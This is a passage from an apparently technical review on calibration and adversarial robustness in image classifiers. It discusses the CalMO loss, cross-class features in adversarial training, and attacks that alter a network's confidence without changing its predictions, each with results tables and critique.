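Here $x'$ is the image after a three-step PGD attack that may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the attack changes the network's probabilities more. The third term grows as the output margin changes more steeply around the image.

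They compared CalMO with other losses by training ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The table gives results on test images.

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, focal loss | ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
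| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 1.7% |

CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimiser, with no loss of accuracy. The gain was largest with Muon, which produces unusually large margins on training images. The attack penalty alone brought Muon's ECE down to 5.2% and the steepness penalty alone to 4.6%, but together they brought it down to 1.9%. With SGD and AdamW, focal loss did better than CalMO.

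The experiment was small. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 28 passes through the data, and the figures are averages over three runs. With SGD and cross-entropy, the standard deviation of ECE was 2.1 points, nearly as large as the improvement from CalMO.

These results support a link between calibration and output margins, but they do not show that confidence itself makes a network vulnerable or that CalMO moves the decision boundary further from the data. In the earlier classifier with the score $w(x-2)$, the margin has a gradient of size $w$, so the steepness penalty is $0.01w^2$. This penalty limits confidence by keeping $w$ small, but an input at 2.5 remains 0.5 from the boundary. The attack penalty is a form of adversarial training and could well increase the input margin, but Morosini and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack.

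### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied how a network's features change during adversarial training. They wanted to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines while the cross-entropy training loss keeps falling.

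Their explanation concerns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a bird, but they also raise the logit for "truck". Wei and colleagues argue that, once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by dropping shared features and relying on those unique to each class. The network then has less evidence left when an attack disturbs the unique features.

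To measure sharing, they looked at the last layer, where each logit is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. For each class $i$, they averaged these products over attacked test images of that class, which gives a vector $A_i$ with one entry per feature. They then added up the positive similarities between classes:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert},\,0\right)$$

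CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the sum has 90 terms.

| Stage of training | CAS | Average per term | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 0.19 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 0.28 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch (200) | 9.0 | 0.10 | 42.5% |

CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a Vision Transformer. It hardly changed when training used very small perturbations, which cause little robust overfitting. It also did not fall much when the network learned partly from a teacher's probabilities, which are softer than ordinary labels and can reflect similarities between classes, such as cars and trucks.

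The study did not measure confidence, so it cannot show that growing confidence caused the change. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on unaltered images, CAS showed no clear change late in training, even though confidence also keeps growing during such ordinary training.

CAS is also an imperfect measure of how many features a network uses. A network with 50 features for each class and none in common would score zero. The result depends on the averaging as well. When the researchers compared all pairs of individual images instead of class averages, the similarities stayed near zero throughout training. The decline reappeared when they compared each image only with its closest match in the other class.

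CAS also doesn't track robustness closely. At the last epoch, the network had a much lower CAS than at epoch 10 but was more robust. Memorisation could also explain the late decline in robustness, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the network memorises attacked training images.

Their account of the loss also needs a correction. Suppose a car image has logits of 3 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for each of the other eight classes, which gives a loss of 0.43. If wheels add 2 to both the car and truck logits, the loss falls to 0.17. Adding another 2 to both lowers it to 0.13, but further equal increases can't bring it below 0.127 because the gap between the car and truck logits stays at 2. Shared features with equal weights therefore eventually have almost no further effect on this image's loss, but they never raise it. Something else has to remove them, perhaps the weight decay used in these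 experiments.

Wei and colleagues also prove that training can eliminate shared features, but for a linear model with three classes and a loss that is not cross-entropy. Their loss falls in proportion to the output margin, so its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. At the minimum, the weights on unique and shared features are

$$w_{\text{unique}} = \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{shared}} = \frac{\max(\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi,\;0)}{\lambda}$$

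where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature when it is present, $\varepsilon$ is the attack limit and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the shared weight reaches zero at an attack limit of 0.36, while the unique weight lasts until 0.5. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 raises the first limit to 0.41. These formulas describe only the end of training, so they do not explain why a network would first learn shared features and then drop them.

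The proof uses label smoothing in place of a teacher, which is reasonable in a model where all classes are equally similar. On real images the two can differ, because a teacher's probabilities can preserve information about similar classes that label smoothing erases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that information about similar classes helps than that lower confidence does.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

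An attacker can also target calibration without changing the predicted class. In *Calibration Attack*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) slightly altered images to raise or lower a network's confidence, keeping a change only if the predicted class stayed the same. Their main attack needs only the network's output probabilities. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

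| Aim of the attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% | 0.916 |
| Lower confidence | 54.0% | 0.465 |
| Raise confidence | 12.4% | 0.996 |
| Lower it on right answers, raise it on wrong ones | 60.6% | 0.502 |
| Make it random | 55.8% | 0.514 |

The attack that lowered confidence did far more damage because the network was usually right and already confident. Raising confidence could do much less because the error rate was only about 12%.

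These attacks show that a network can keep its accuracy on perturbed images while its calibration gets much worse. But the attack that lowers confidence is closely related to an ordinary adversarial attack. Obadinma and colleagues shrink the gap between the two largest probabilities until it falls below 0.01, which puts the image almost on the decision boundary, and an ordinary attack would continue across it. The attack that raises confidence separates accuracy from calibration more clearly, because it more than doubled the ECE while making the network more confident in the predictions it had already made.

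An attacker can do harm by lowering a network's confidence without causing any misclassification. If a system rejects low-confidence inputs, as in the method of Stutz and colleagues, the attacker can make it reject images that the network classifies correctly.
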